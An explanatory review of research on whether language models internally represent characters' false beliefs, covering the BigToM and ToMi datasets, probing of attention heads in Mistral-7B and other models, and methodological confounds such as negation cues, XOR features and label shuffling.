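# How language models internally represent what other agents believe

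## The false-belief test and the ways of looking inside a model

A large language model is a neural network that has learned, from very large amounts of text, to predict how a passage continues. Some passages are hard to continue well without keeping track of what a character believes. If a woman leaves her keys on the table and her brother puts them in a drawer while she is out, the sensible next sentence has her look for them on the table. Psychologists call this ability theory of mind, which means attributing beliefs, desires and other mental states to people and using them to predict what those people will do. Researchers have given language models psychologists' tests of this ability, and some have also examined a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while it processes a text, to find out whether they carry information about what the character believes as well as what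 is true, and whether the model uses that information.

The standard test is the false-belief task, which asks what someone thinks or will do when their belief no longer matches the facts. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published the original in 1983. In the best-known later version, Sally hides a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. A child is then asked where Sally will look when she comes back. The right answer is the basket, but to give it, the child must set aside their own knowledge of where the marble is. The belief has to be false because, if Sally had watched the move, a child who tracks her belief and a child who reports the facts would both answer "in the box."

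Researchers often test language models with pairs of stories. For *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?*, Trott, Jones and colleagues (2022) wrote 12 new plots that could not have been in the training data of OpenAI's GPT-3. In one, Sean puts a book in a box and Anna moves it to a basket. Sean watches her move it in the true-belief condition but is in the kitchen in the false-belief condition. Every passage mentions each location twice, and the researchers varied which was mentioned first and which last, so that a model could not score well by always naming the most recent one. GPT-3 favoured the correct location 74.5% of the time, compared with 82.7% for human readers who passed the attention checks.

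### Noor's milk pitcher

Training a classifier on a model's activations takes far more than a dozen story plots. *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models* (Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues, 2023) provides BigToM, a dataset of 5,000 test items. GPT-4 wrote the sentences, but every story follows a template set by the researchers: a setting, something the protagonist wants, something the protagonist perceives, the belief that results, an event that changes the situation, and a sentence on whether the protagonist notices the event. The researchers filled in the template 200 times and drew 25 conditions from each version.

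Several papers use the same example, a story about a barista named Noor. A customer asks for a cappuccino with oat milk, and Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk. While she is busy with something else, a coworker who did not hear the request swaps the oat milk for almond milk. The story has two versions, which are worded identically except that Noor sees the swap in one and not in the other.

To study how a model processes the story, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) add a short statement about the pitcher to the end and feed the whole text to the model without asking it anything. They give each pair of story and statement two labels: the protagonist's label is whether Noor would believe the statement, and the oracle's label is whether an observer who knows every fact in the story would believe it.

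| Version of the story | Statement added at the end | Protagonist's label | Oracle's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noor sees the swap (true belief) | The milk pitcher contains almond milk | True | True |
| Noor sees the swap (true belief) | The milk pitcher contains oat milk | False | False |
| Noor does not see the swap (false belief) | The milk pitcher contains almond milk | False | True |
| Noor does not see the swap (false belief) | The milk pitcher contains oat milk | True | False |

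The labels agree when Noor sees the swap and disagree when she doesn't. A classifier that has learned only the facts of the story will therefore match the protagonist's label in two of the four rows, which is no better than chance.

The oracle label marks only what is true in the story. Zhu and colleagues nonetheless describe it as the model's own belief, as do Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2024), who refer to beliefs of "self and others" in *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*. The way researchers assign these labels doesn't establish whether they capture any belief of the model's own.

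### Three tasks and three scores

BigToM also works as an ordinary test, with a question and two possible answers after each story. Its main questions come in three forms.

In Forward Belief, the model reads what the protagonist perceived and must say what the protagonist believes, such as whether Noor thinks the pitcher holds oat milk or almond milk.

Forward Action asks what the protagonist will do. Rashid is hiking to a summit in clear weather when fog rolls in, and he does not notice it. Will he carry on confidently, or consider waiting for the fog to clear? The story never states his belief after the fog arrives, so the answer has to go through a belief that the reader must infer. If what people do depends on what they perceive only by way of what they believe, the prediction is

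P(action | percept, desire) = Σ P(action | desire, belief) × P(belief | percept),

where the sum runs over the beliefs Rashid might hold.

In Backward Belief, the reader has to work back from a character's action to a belief that would explain it, without knowing what the character perceived. In one story, Mei, a pearl diver, has spotted a promising oyster. An octopus opens it, revealing that it is empty, and swims away. The reader learns that Mei dives down to collect the oyster, but not whether she noticed what happened. People find this hard too. The human participants of Gandhi and colleagues got 82% right in the true-belief condition and 72% in the false-belief condition. The researchers attribute this to real uncertainty in the stories, since a character might have found out in some way that isn't in the text.

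Each task has a score for the true-belief stories, a score for the false-belief stories, and a score for the share of scenarios in which the model gets both versions right. The last score matters most because a reader who missed the swap in the false-belief version of Noor's story would still give the right answer, "oat milk". Gandhi and colleagues therefore give credit for a false-belief answer only if the model also gets the matching true-belief story right. A model that guesses between two options will score about 50% on each version but only about 25% on both. A model that always answers as if the character knew everything will score high on the true-belief stories and low on the false-belief ones. GPT-3.5 came close to this pattern in the results that Zhu and colleagues tabulate for Forward Action. It was right in 97% of true-belief stories and 19% of false-belief stories, and it got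 both versions right in 17% of scenarios. Averaging the first two scores would have given 58%, which would have made the model look more capable than the joint score does.

BigToM stories can include or omit a sentence such as "Noor believes that the milk pitcher contains oat milk" before the swap. Without it, the reader must infer her initial belief from the fact that she poured the milk. Gandhi and colleagues found that many models did worse on Forward Belief with the sentence, apparently because they stuck to the stated belief even after Noor had seen the swap. They had expected the sentence to make the task easier. Zhu and colleagues leave it out when they test their models.

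### Why look inside at all?

High scores on false-belief tests are not enough to show that a model represents beliefs, because small changes to a story can make it fail. Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-4 solved 75% of a set of false-belief tasks, about the level of a six-year-old. But Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, made small changes to stories that an earlier model, GPT-3.5, had passed. In one, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and cannot see inside; GPT-3.5 correctly completed "She believes that the bag is full of" with "chocolate". When Ullman made the bag transparent, the model still gave "chocolate" a probability of 95%. In another, Mark moves a cat from a basket to a box, and GPT-3.5 gave a probability of 99% to the completion that Mark himself thinks the cat is in the basket. Gandhi and colleagues replied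 that some such failures concern perception rather than belief, since GPT-4 coped with the transparent containers once they added a line stating that the character could see through them. Newer models still fail on some variations. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, wrote 14 new items on Ullman's principles. Claude, with its step-by-step reasoning switched on, got full marks on ten and none on the other four, where the containers were transparent or the object lay *on* them instead of in them. None of the models they tested, including GPT-5, scored on the "on" items. The test is very small, but its results are consistent with a recent overview, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), which concludes that frontier models match people on many of these tests but remain brittle when the format changes.

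In *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) argue that people who disagree about whether models have theory of mind are often asking different questions. Some ask whether a model gives the answers a person would give, and others ask whether it arrives at them by the same kind of computation. Hu and colleagues give the example of a lookup table, which can return the right product of two numbers without containing any procedure for multiplying. Better tests would help, but evidence about how a model computes its answers has to come at least partly from its activations.

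Studying a model's activations requires access to them. A researcher who can only send questions to a company's model gets text back and cannot see or change the activations that produced it. Studies of internal belief representations have therefore relied heavily on models whose parameters anyone can download. Zhu and colleagues used Mistral-7B-Instruct and DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat, each with about seven billion parameters, and Bortoletto and colleagues used 12 models from the Pythia and Llama-2 families. All of these are much weaker than the systems that de Haan and colleagues questioned, so a finding about the activations of Mistral-7B does not by itself explain how GPT-5 answers.

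### What there is to look at

These models are transformers, like nearly all large language models. The model cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. It then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer reads from a token's vector, computes something, and adds the result back in, so the vector accumulates information from layer to layer. This running vector is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every possible next token.

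Layers have two kinds of component, attention heads and feed-forward blocks. Each layer has many attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and different heads can copy different information. Feed-forward blocks process the vector at each token separately. Both components use parameters that stay fixed after training to compute new activations for each text.

Information in these models flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. The two versions of Noor's story differ only in the last sentence, where she either sees or does not see the swap, so the activations before that point must be identical. Any difference in how the model represents her belief must arise from that sentence onwards. The one-way flow also explains why Zhu and colleagues, and later Bortoletto and colleagues, take their readings at the final token of the added statement, the only position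 that can draw on the whole text. Zhu and colleagues read the output of each attention head there, while Bortoletto and colleagues read the residual stream, which combines the contributions of the heads and feed-forward blocks.

### Reading, adding, swapping, removing

The simplest way to study activations is to read them with a linear probe, a classifier that learns to predict a label, such as the protagonist's label in the table above, from a weighted sum of activations. Researchers train the probe on some stories and test it on others. If it does well above chance, the label is linearly decodable, meaning that the information is present in a form that a simple classifier can pick up. The protagonist's label depends on whether "Noor saw the swap" and "the statement is true" have the same truth value, so no weighted sum of these two separate facts yields it. If a probe succeeds on all four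 rows, the model has therefore already combined the two facts in some way in the activations being read. This doesn't show whether the model uses the result, because a probe reads activations without changing them.

In steering, the researcher adds a chosen vector to the activations while the model runs and checks whether its output changes. The vector may be the direction a probe has found, or the average difference between the activations for two contrasting sets of texts. In the version where Noor misses the swap, one might add a vector meant to favour her belief about the pitcher and see whether a model that had answered "almond milk" now answers "oat milk". A changed answer shows that pushing the activations in that direction affects the output. It is weaker evidence about how the model normally reaches an answer, because a large enough push can produce activations that no ordinary story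 would.

An interchange intervention uses activations that the model actually produced instead of invented values. The researcher runs the model on both versions of the story, takes the activations at one place (a particular token and layer, say) from the run in which Noor sees the swap, and puts them into the same place in the run in which she does not. If this changes the model's answer from "oat milk" to "almond milk", the transplanted activations carried something that decides between the two answers. The method is therefore suited to finding where in the model, and at what point in the text, the information that determines an answer is located. By repeating it at different places, researchers can trace the route from the sentence about what Noor saw to the answer about what she believes.

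In ablation, researchers remove a component, or set its output to zero, and test the model again to see whether it needs that component for the task. A lower score on false-belief questions means little by itself, because a model that can no longer understand English will also fail them. Researchers have to show that the model's other abilities are intact. An unchanged score is ambiguous too, since another part of the network may be able to do the same job.

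## Reading characters' beliefs from activations

Several later studies take their method from an experiment that Zhu and colleagues ran on Mistral-7B-Instruct, a model from 2023. The researchers gave the model BigToM stories with an added statement, like those about Noor's pitcher, and recorded the output of every attention head at the last token. Mistral-7B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so each text yields 1,024 sets of 128 activations. For each head, they trained one linear probe to predict the protagonist's label and another to predict the oracle's.

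### How the probes work

Each probe is a logistic regression:

ŷ = σ(xW + b)

Here x is the list of 128 numbers that the head outputs at the last token, W is a list of 128 weights, and xW is the sum of each number times its weight. The probe adds a constant b to this sum, then applies the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), to get a number between 0 and 1. This number, ŷ, is the probe's estimate of the probability that the label is "True".

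Training looks for the W and b that make the following loss as small as possible over N examples:

L = −(1/N) Σ [y log ŷ + (1 − y) log(1 − ŷ)]

The correct label y is 1 for "True" and 0 for "False". The loss is low when the probe gives the correct labels a high probability, and it rises steeply as that probability approaches zero. Training changes only W and b, not the language model's parameters.

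The probe's weights, W, also define a direction, and moving a head's activations along it raises the probe's estimate. Researchers can compare these directions to examine whether two probes trained on different tasks detect the same thing.

### Facts are easier to read than beliefs

A linear probe can read the oracle's label from many attention heads, in all but the earliest layers and most accurately in the middle ones. For the protagonist's label, probes on most heads do no better than guessing, but Zhu and colleagues report over 80% accuracy for a group of heads in the middle layers. In their appendix, they average the results of training on 100 random splits of the data, and the best head reaches 78.3%. This is probably the better estimate, since the highest of 1,024 scores on any one split is likely to be partly luck.

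| What the probe predicts | Chance | Best head | Best head, true-belief stories | Best head, false-belief stories | Layers of the ten best heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle's label | 50% | 97.8% | 97.7% | 97.8% | 13–15 |
| Protagonist's label | 50% | 78.3% | 80.7% | 76.2% | 10 |
| Both labels at once | 25% | 79.0% | 84.0% | 75.3% | 12–16 |

Like the oracle's label, the truth of ordinary statements is easiest to read from the middle layers of a network. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Bürger and colleagues trained linear probes on true and false statements. In small models such as Llama-3-8B, probes on the middle layers predicted truth best.

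The best head's accuracy on the protagonist's label is 78.3%, only about three points above the 75% possible from simpler information. If a head carried only two separate facts, whether Noor saw the swap and whether the statement is true, a weighted sum of them could still get three of the four combinations of story and statement right. Zhu and colleagues tested whether each of the ten best heads exceeds 75%, and all ten passed, though they don't explain why they chose that threshold.

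The best head scores about equally well on both versions of the story, which is a better reason to think it carries more than the two separate facts. A rule that gets three combinations right would be perfect on one version and no better than chance on the other, and the head's scores vary too little from split to split for the averaging to hide such a pattern. So the head probably carries some combination of the two facts, though a noisy one. The statistical test adds less evidence than its p-values suggest, because all 100 splits reuse the same stories and the correction for multiple testing covers only ten heads, which the researchers picked from 1,024.

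### Predicting both labels at once

Zhu and colleagues also trained a probe on each head to predict the two labels together. It has four possible answers: both labels true, both false, only the protagonist's true, or only the oracle's true. The probe computes a separate weighted sum for each answer, z₁ to z₄, and turns the four sums into probabilities with the softmax function:

P(answer k) = e^(z_k) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + e^(z₃) + e^(z₄))

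The best head reached 79.0% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing. Zhu and colleagues conclude that some individual heads carry both labels jointly, including whether the protagonist and the oracle agree. In BigToM, though, the two agree exactly when the protagonist notices the event, so a head that carries the content of the story's last sentence also carries whether they agree.

The four-way probe is also less demanding than it looks. The four combinations can be drawn as the corners of a square, with Noor seeing the swap on the left and missing it on the right, and the statement true at the top and false at the bottom. The protagonist's label is "True" at the top left and bottom right, and no straight line separates those two corners from the other two. But a four-way probe only has to tell the corners apart, which it can do even if the model has not combined the two facts.

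The four-way probe seems to extract something from layer 12 that a probe for the protagonist's label alone can't. The four-way probe's best head is in layer 12, where it gets both labels right 79.0% of the time, so it must get the protagonist's label right at least that often. But no head in layer 12 is among the ten best for the protagonist's label alone, and the lowest of those ten scored 76.5%.

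The same caution applies to the non-linear probes in the appendix, which are small neural networks with one hidden layer of 256 units. These probes were more accurate overall, which Zhu and colleagues take as a sign that some heads represent beliefs in a more complex form than a linear probe can read. That may be right, but a network with a hidden layer can also combine two separate facts, so some of the combining may happen in the probe instead of in Mistral.

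Unlike the two simpler probes, the four-way probe supplies a direction for the case in which the protagonist's label is true and the oracle's is false. This direction matters most in a false-belief story, and Zhu and colleagues use it in the rest of their analysis.

### Do the same heads work on other tasks?

The researchers repeated the procedure for BigToM's two other tasks. In Forward Action, the final statement describes what the protagonist might do instead of what they might believe. In Backward Belief, the story also includes the protagonist's next action. Heads with accurate four-way probes on one task tended to have accurate probes on the others. The probes' directions were also similar across tasks, as measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Zhu and colleagues suggest that some heads carry a representation of belief that is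 common to all three tasks. But the tasks also share BigToM's template and much of its wording, so a probe could transfer between them because of those similarities instead.

ToMi, an older dataset from a different source, provides a better test. Its stories consist of short, mechanical sentences. In one, Evelyn and Owen enter a cellar where a belt is in a bathtub. Evelyn leaves, and Owen moves the belt to an envelope. The statement is an action, such as "Look for the belt in the bathtub." Across Mistral's heads, four-way accuracy on ToMi and on BigToM had a correlation of 0.86. Part of this must come from heads that do badly on both datasets, like those in the earliest layers. The probe directions for the two datasets were only moderately similar, and less similar than those for different tasks within BigToM. So it is easier to predict which heads will be useful on new stories than exactly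 what a probe will find in them. Still, Mistral's ToMi answers improved when the researchers steered it with the BigToM directions.

For the second model, DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat, the appendix shows the accuracies as heat maps, without numbers. The accuracies differ between models and tasks, but the overall pattern is the same as in Mistral. In all three BigToM tasks, linear probes can recover both labels from some heads, and they recover the oracle's more readily. On ToMi, too, probes predicted the oracle's label well from most DeepSeek heads, but the protagonist's from only a few in the middle layers.

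### Which words matter

If a probe detects the protagonist's belief, its result should depend on the parts of the story that determine that belief. To check this, Zhu and colleagues fed stories to Mistral and measured how far the activations of the best heads extended along the direction for "protagonist true, oracle false". They then calculated the gradient for each input token, which is how much this measurement would change if the token's vector changed slightly. A large gradient means the measurement is sensitive to that token.

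The gradients were largest for the protagonist's desire and first action, the event that changes the situation, and the words about whether the protagonist noticed it. In Noor's story, these are the order for oat milk, the filling of the pitcher, the swap, and the sentence about what she saw. A reader needs most of this information to work out the two labels, so the result is evidence against the probes depending on irrelevant details such as Noor's job.

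This is not strong evidence, though. Those four parts make up nearly all of a BigToM story apart from its opening sentence. The paper shows gradients for only a handful of example stories. A gradient also describes the effect of a tiny change to a token's vector, so it doesn't show how the measurement would change if "sees" were replaced with "does not see".

### From text to video

*From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used the same kind of probe on models that take video as well as text. Its dataset, GridToM, has 1,296 pairs of videos and written descriptions. Each video shows two coloured triangles moving between three rooms on a small grid. In one scenario, the white triangle goes into the red room and the yellow triangle then goes into the green room. White later moves to the purple room. Yellow can see the move if it has left its door open, but if it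 has closed the door, it should still believe that white is in the red room.

Li and colleagues trained a logistic probe on each attention head of LLaVA-Next-Video and Qwen2-VL, using 148 samples for training and validation. They published the accuracies as heat maps without numerical values. In LLaVA-Next-Video, many heads predicted the protagonist's label accurately, from the middle layers to the last. Only a small group of heads had done so in Mistral. The researchers attributed the wide spread of accurate heads to the simplicity of the grid world.

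The way they built the examples suggests another explanation. In the false-belief stories, the "correct" examples show the video from the protagonist's point of view, with everything beyond the closed door masked. The "incorrect" examples show the full video. A probe could tell these apart by what is on screen, without any information about what the protagonist believes. The researchers also probed LLaVA-Next-Video on MMToM-QA, a dataset about people searching for objects at home, in which the correct and incorrect examples differ only in their text. This avoids the problem. They report that the method works there too, but again they give no figures.

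*Video-Only ToM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, uses real footage from EgoToM, a set of first-person videos with multiple-choice questions about the goals, beliefs and next actions of the person filming. In one video, someone is assembling a computer, and the right answer is that they believe it needs more components. Probes on LLaVA-Next-Video separated right answers from wrong ones best in the middle layers and less well in later layers. But these probes have no separate labels for what the person believes and what is true, so an accurate probe may only be detecting which answer fits the video.

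*Decomposing Theory of Mind* (2025) combines BigToM with 45 probes on Gemma-3-4B. Each probe detects a type of "cognitive action" that someone demonstrates in a short first-person narrative. The probes therefore identify what kind of thinking a text describes, but not what a particular character believes.

### Readable but not necessarily used

When Zhu and colleagues asked Mistral-7B-Instruct directly what the protagonist believes, it was right in 95% of the true-belief stories but only 33% of the false-belief ones. Yet a probe on the best attention head recovered the protagonist's label for 76% of the false-belief examples. Although the comparison somewhat favours the probe, which was trained on labelled examples while Mistral had to answer without any, the activations evidently held more information about the protagonist's belief than the answers showed. Zhu and colleagues think the poor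 answers may result from activations that favour the oracle's label.

Gaps of this kind are common outside theory of mind. *What do your logits know?* (2026) reviews earlier probing work and concludes that the residual stream holds information that does not appear in the model's next-token predictions, sometimes including the right answer to a question the model got wrong.

An accurate probe therefore shows that the activations contain the information in a simple form, which is a substantial finding for the protagonist's label. A failed probe shows less, because the information may be missing or may only be in a form that a linear probe can't read, as *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) notes. Neither result shows whether the rest of the network uses the information, so *Agentic Large Language Models* goes too far when it infers from Zhu and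 colleagues' probes that the models "can appreciate" that a protagonist's belief differs from their own.

Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, show that a probe can perfectly detect a distinction at a word even when the model doesn't rely on it there. They used texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a linear probe on the activations at the colour word classified the colour as Anna's belief or the real one with 100% accuracy in every layer from 1 to 28. In several models, they also found the part of the activations at that word that controls which colour the model names. Swapping it changed answers about reality about as strongly as answers about Anna's belief. The part that selects between belief and reality was at the end of the question.

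## What else a belief probe could be reading

A probe that predicts the protagonist's label is evidence about belief only if no simpler feature of the text predicts the same label. BigToM's stories are short and all follow one template, so such a feature may well exist. Working out how the labels are built helps to find it.

### How the labels are built

Noor's label matches the oracle's when she sees the swap and is its opposite when she misses it, since the story offers only two kinds of milk. Writing +1 for yes and −1 for no turns this into a multiplication:

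P = S × O

Here S is whether Noor saw the swap, O is the oracle's label and P is the protagonist's label.

| Noor and the swap | Statement | S | O | P | Does the statement name the milk that comes last in the story? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sees it | Almond milk | +1 | +1 | +1 | Yes |
| Sees it | Oat milk | +1 | −1 | −1 | No |
| Does not see it | Almond milk | −1 | +1 | −1 | Yes |
| Does not see it | Oat milk | −1 | −1 | +1 | No |

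O and S each match P in only two of the four rows, so neither predicts the protagonist's label better than chance.

A weighted sum of the two also fails. Suppose a probe computes w₁S + w₂O + b and outputs "True" when the result is positive. The first and last rows require w₁ + w₂ + b > 0 and −w₁ − w₂ + b > 0, which sum to b > 0. The two middle rows require w₁ − w₂ + b < 0 and −w₁ + w₂ + b < 0, which sum to b < 0. So no values of w₁, w₂ and b satisfy all four rows.

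All of this depends on having equal numbers of each row. If 70% of the stories were false-belief stories, a probe could score 70% by predicting the opposite of the facts. If all of them were, S would always be −1 and the formula would become P = −O. A belief probe trained on such a set is a fact probe with the signs of W and b reversed. This reversal turns the probe's estimate ŷ into 1 − ŷ, so the two probes would be wrong on exactly the same examples.

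The Mistral results show how misleading this could be. The probe on the best head for the oracle's label was right on 97.8% of false-belief examples. Flipping that probe's answers would give the protagonist's label on the same 97.8%, well above the 76.2% from the best head when Zhu and colleagues trained probes on the protagonist's label. Only the true-belief stories would reveal the flip, since the flipped probe would get about 2% of them right.

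A similar problem arises if each story is paired only with the true statement. O is then always +1, so P = S, and the probe only needs to detect whether Noor saw the swap. Zhu and colleagues avoid both problems by pairing both versions of each story with both statements.

### What balance leaves open

Balancing the set blocks shortcuts that rely on a single fact, but not shortcuts that combine two cues. One cue is in the last column of the table: the true statement always names the later milk, because the swap comes after Noor fills the pitcher. The other is the phrase "does not see", which appears only when she misses the swap. Together they give a rule that gets every row right without any concept of belief: accept the earlier milk after "does not see", and the later milk otherwise.

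The wording varies a little across BigToM. In the false-belief stories that Zhu and colleagues print, a potter "does not feel" the heat of her kiln and a florist "does not notice" her wilted flowers, so the common cue is a "not" near the end of the story. The order of mention also varies slightly. Ravi, a mango farmer, does not see a monkey "eating the ripe mangoes", so his story ends by mentioning the old state of the branch. But it still introduces the old state first and the change second, as Noor's does.

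The statements alone may also hint at which one is true. In many of these stories something goes wrong, such as a cat crushing the tomatoes, sediment damaging the coral or a power cut turning off the projector. The true statement then describes the bad outcome, and a probe could learn to recognise bad outcomes without using the story. Cues like these might explain why Bortoletto and colleagues could read the oracle's label with 95% accuracy even from Pythia-70m. That model has only six layers and 70 million parameters, so it is unlikely to track the events in a story.

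A result from Bortoletto and colleagues points to the same conclusion. In their example prompts, the added statement is "Noor believes the milk pitcher contains oat milk", whereas Zhu and colleagues left out "Noor believes". With the longer wording, the protagonist's label is whether the whole sentence is true, and the oracle's label is whether the clause inside it is true. The protagonist's label was harder to read in every family of models that Bortoletto and colleagues tested, although one might expect the truth of the whole sentence to be easier to read than the truth of the clause.

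ToMi, the dataset of short mechanical stories, removes one of the cues. Evelyn leaves the cellar before Owen moves the belt, and no sentence states that she did not see the move. But a probe could use "exited" as a cue instead of "does not see", and the belt's real location again comes last. Trott and colleagues varied the order of mention in their questions to GPT-3, and Steele and colleagues randomised it in their two-colour texts.

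Mistral's heads may still represent the belief rather than the shortcut. The two produce the same labels on these stories, so no accuracy score can show which one the heads represent.

### Combinations that a model may never use

A defender of the probes could reply that a model would combine "does not see" with the order of mention only to work out what Noor believes.

Sam Marks (2024), in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, was surprised to find evidence against this assumption. The protagonist's label is the XOR, short for "exclusive or", of "Noor missed the swap" and "the statement is true", which means it is "True" when exactly one of them holds.

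Marks gave LLaMA-2-13B statements such as "The city of Calgary is in Canada", along with negated ones such as "The city of Chicago is not in the United States". He put "Alice:" in front of half of them and "Bob:" in front of the rest, then trained linear probes on the layer 14 residual stream at the final full stop. One probe predicted the XOR of "starts with Alice" and "contains the word *not*" almost perfectly, even though it is hard to think of any use for that combination.

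He repeated the test after shuffling the model's parameters, which destroys what it learned in training. Probes could still detect the individual words, but the XOR probe did no better than 75%, the score a probe can get by detecting whether either feature is present. So the XOR probe's success on the trained model seems to come from something the model learned, and not just from the large number of dimensions.

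Readers of the post proposed two kinds of explanation. One is interference, where attention heads that help carry two features carry each slightly differently when the other is present. A consistent difference is enough for a probe to find the XOR. The other is that some of these combinations are useful to the model. One commenter pointed out that a model may need to combine a feature with "not" to handle negation.

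That suggestion matters for BigToM because the false-belief sentence nearly always contains a "not". A model that flips truth values after a negation might produce something close to the protagonist's label for reasons unrelated to what Noor believes. This is speculation, but high probe accuracy does not rule it out.

It is also uncertain how common useless combinations are. One commenter tried a similar test on a different model, combining "Alice" with the sentiment of Amazon reviews. Probes were over 90% accurate on each feature separately but reached at most 75% on the XOR, a result the commenter reported with low confidence. Another commenter found that an XOR probe on Pythia-70m exceeded 75% accuracy only in the last layer, at one point in training.

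These results suggest a better baseline for belief probes than the 75% that Zhu and colleagues used. A researcher could train probes on the same stories to predict a meaningless combination of facts, such as whether the character's name begins with a letter from A to M and whether the statement is true. If probes on Mistral's heads predicted that label as accurately as the protagonist's belief, the 78.3% accuracy of its best head would be very weak evidence that it tracks beliefs.

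### Shuffled labels and smaller probes

Bortoletto and colleagues ran two controls to address a different concern, that a probe might succeed because of its size. Their probe for Llama-2-70B has up to 16,385 adjustable parameters, enough to fit patterns that occur in its training examples only by chance.

In the first, they shuffled the protagonist's labels and trained and tested the probes as before. These probes scored at chance. Probes on the Llama models scored clearly higher with the real labels, but those on the Pythia models scored too low with the real labels for the comparison to mean much.

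The random-label control rules out some mistakes in the experiment, such as test examples leaking into the training set, but it is a weak test of whether the probe is too large. Random labels in the training set hold no information about random labels in the test set, so a probe of any size should score about 50%. A harder version would attach each random label to something that recurs in both sets, such as a character's name. A large probe could then do well by memorising names, and its test score would show whether it does.

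Shuffling the labels also doesn't help with the shortcuts in the previous sections. It breaks the link between the label and Noor's belief, but also the label's link to "does not see", the order of mention and everything else in the story. A probe that relies on those cues would therefore fail on shuffled labels, just as a probe that reads belief would.

For the second control, Bortoletto and colleagues reduced the activations to their top principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. They kept 2, 10, 100 or 1,000 components and trained new probes on them. A small number generally recovered most of the original accuracy. For Llama-2-13B, keeping 100 components cuts the probe from more than five thousand weights to about a hundred, which makes it much less able to fit accidental patterns. They also repeated the shuffled-label test with 100 and 1,000 components,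 and the probes again scored at chance.

This is good evidence that the probes do not depend on their size. Bortoletto and colleagues also conclude that the probes capture "structured belief representations rather than spurious correlations", which doesn't follow. The activations are also affected by whether the story contains a "not" and by which milk comes last, and either could be among the directions that vary most. In Marks's experiment, also on Llama-2-13B, the useless XOR of "Alice" and "not" was visible in principal components 7 to 10, so a useless combination can survive a reduction to ten components.

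Bortoletto and colleagues also report in their appendix that probes for the protagonist's label score below 50% in the early layers. They found the same thing when they reproduced the work of Zhu and colleagues, whose code had hidden it by raising every score below 50% to 50%. They attribute the low scores to overfitting. When they cut training on Llama-2-7B-chat to fewer than ten steps, the scores rose to chance.

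Overfitting alone should bring a probe's accuracy down to 50%, though, not below it. Some of Marks's probes also scored below 50%, and the discussion of his post contains a likely explanation. When researchers split a small, balanced dataset in two, whatever is over-represented in one part is under-represented in the other. Suppose three of Noor's four rows land in the training set and the other lands in the test set. If the fourth row is held out, the training labels are True, False and False, so a probe that has only memorised Noor's story will lean towards "False", but the held-out label is "True". The probe will lean towards the wrong label whichever row is held out. Keeping all versions of a story on the same side of the split would prevent this.

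### Four changes to the prompt

Bortoletto and colleagues also changed the text in four ways that did not affect the correct labels. They expected two of the changes to make the labels harder to read and two to make them easier to read.

| Variation | What changes | Expected effect | Accuracy on the protagonist's label | Accuracy on the oracle's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Ten random tokens come before the statement | Harder | Generally lower | Stays high |
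| Misleading | A statement from another story is added | Harder | Lower in all models | Slightly lower, about 95% |
| Time Specification | The statement begins with "In the end" | Easier | Generally lower | Stays high |
| Initial Belief | The story states what Noor believes before the swap | Easier | Higher | Stays high |

They conclude that models represent the facts robustly and other people's beliefs in a brittle way. The two labels do differ in this respect, but the variations show different things.

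The Misleading condition partly tests the effect of token position. In the example, the text about Noor ends with "The water valve is closed." The probe reads the final token, which is now part of that sentence, so we have less reason to expect a judgment about Noor's milk there. Position can't be the whole explanation, though, because the oracle's label for Noor's statement remains about 95% readable from the same token.

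Time Specification adds "In the end" to clarify which moment a belief statement refers to. "Noor believes the milk pitcher contains oat milk" is true at the start of both stories, but by the end it is true only in the version where she misses the swap. If the probes did poorly because the model was evaluating the statement at the wrong moment, the added phrase should have improved their results, but it did not.

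Initial Belief did help, possibly because the extra sentence is an almost exact copy of one of the statements, so the model can match the two by their wording. The model still has to account for what Noor saw, since the copied statement is wrong when she saw the swap. But Gandhi and colleagues found that the same sentence made many models' *answers* worse. They tested different models, so the two results don't directly contradict each other, but theirs is a reason not to treat a more readable label as a sign of better reasoning.

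A shortcut could be as brittle as a belief. All four variations leave "does not see" and the order of the two milks in place, so the shortcut rule still gives the right labels. But a model has to combine the two cues before a linear probe can use the rule, and random tokens could disturb that step as easily as they could disturb an inference about belief. The brittleness suggests that the protagonist's label depends on a more fragile computation than the oracle's, but it doesn't show what that computation is.

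### Who saw what, and who believes what

Whether a character saw an event and what the character believes are separate questions, and models can do well on one and badly on the other. *Perceptions to Beliefs* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2024) tested the two separately on eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama-3 70B Instruct.

Jung and colleagues labelled every sentence or remark in two sets of texts with the people who perceived it. One set was a sample of 600 story-and-question pairs from ToMi. The other came from FANToM, a dataset of conversations that people leave and rejoin. In one conversation, Gianna goes to change her clothes while Sara and Javier talk about training a dog called Bruno, and then she comes back.

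The models first had to produce these labels themselves. On average, they named the right people for 78.1% of sentences in ToMi and 92.6% of remarks in FANToM, and most did about equally well in true-belief and false-belief stories. The researchers then gave the models the correct labels and asked the usual belief questions. The labels hardly improved their scores, except on ToMi's true-belief stories, and the models still did worse on false beliefs than on true ones.

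The first result is weaker than it looks because it averages over every sentence. In ToMi, only one sentence describes the move that matters, so a model could score well and still get that sentence wrong. The second result does not have this weakness, because the models were given the correct information and failed to use it.

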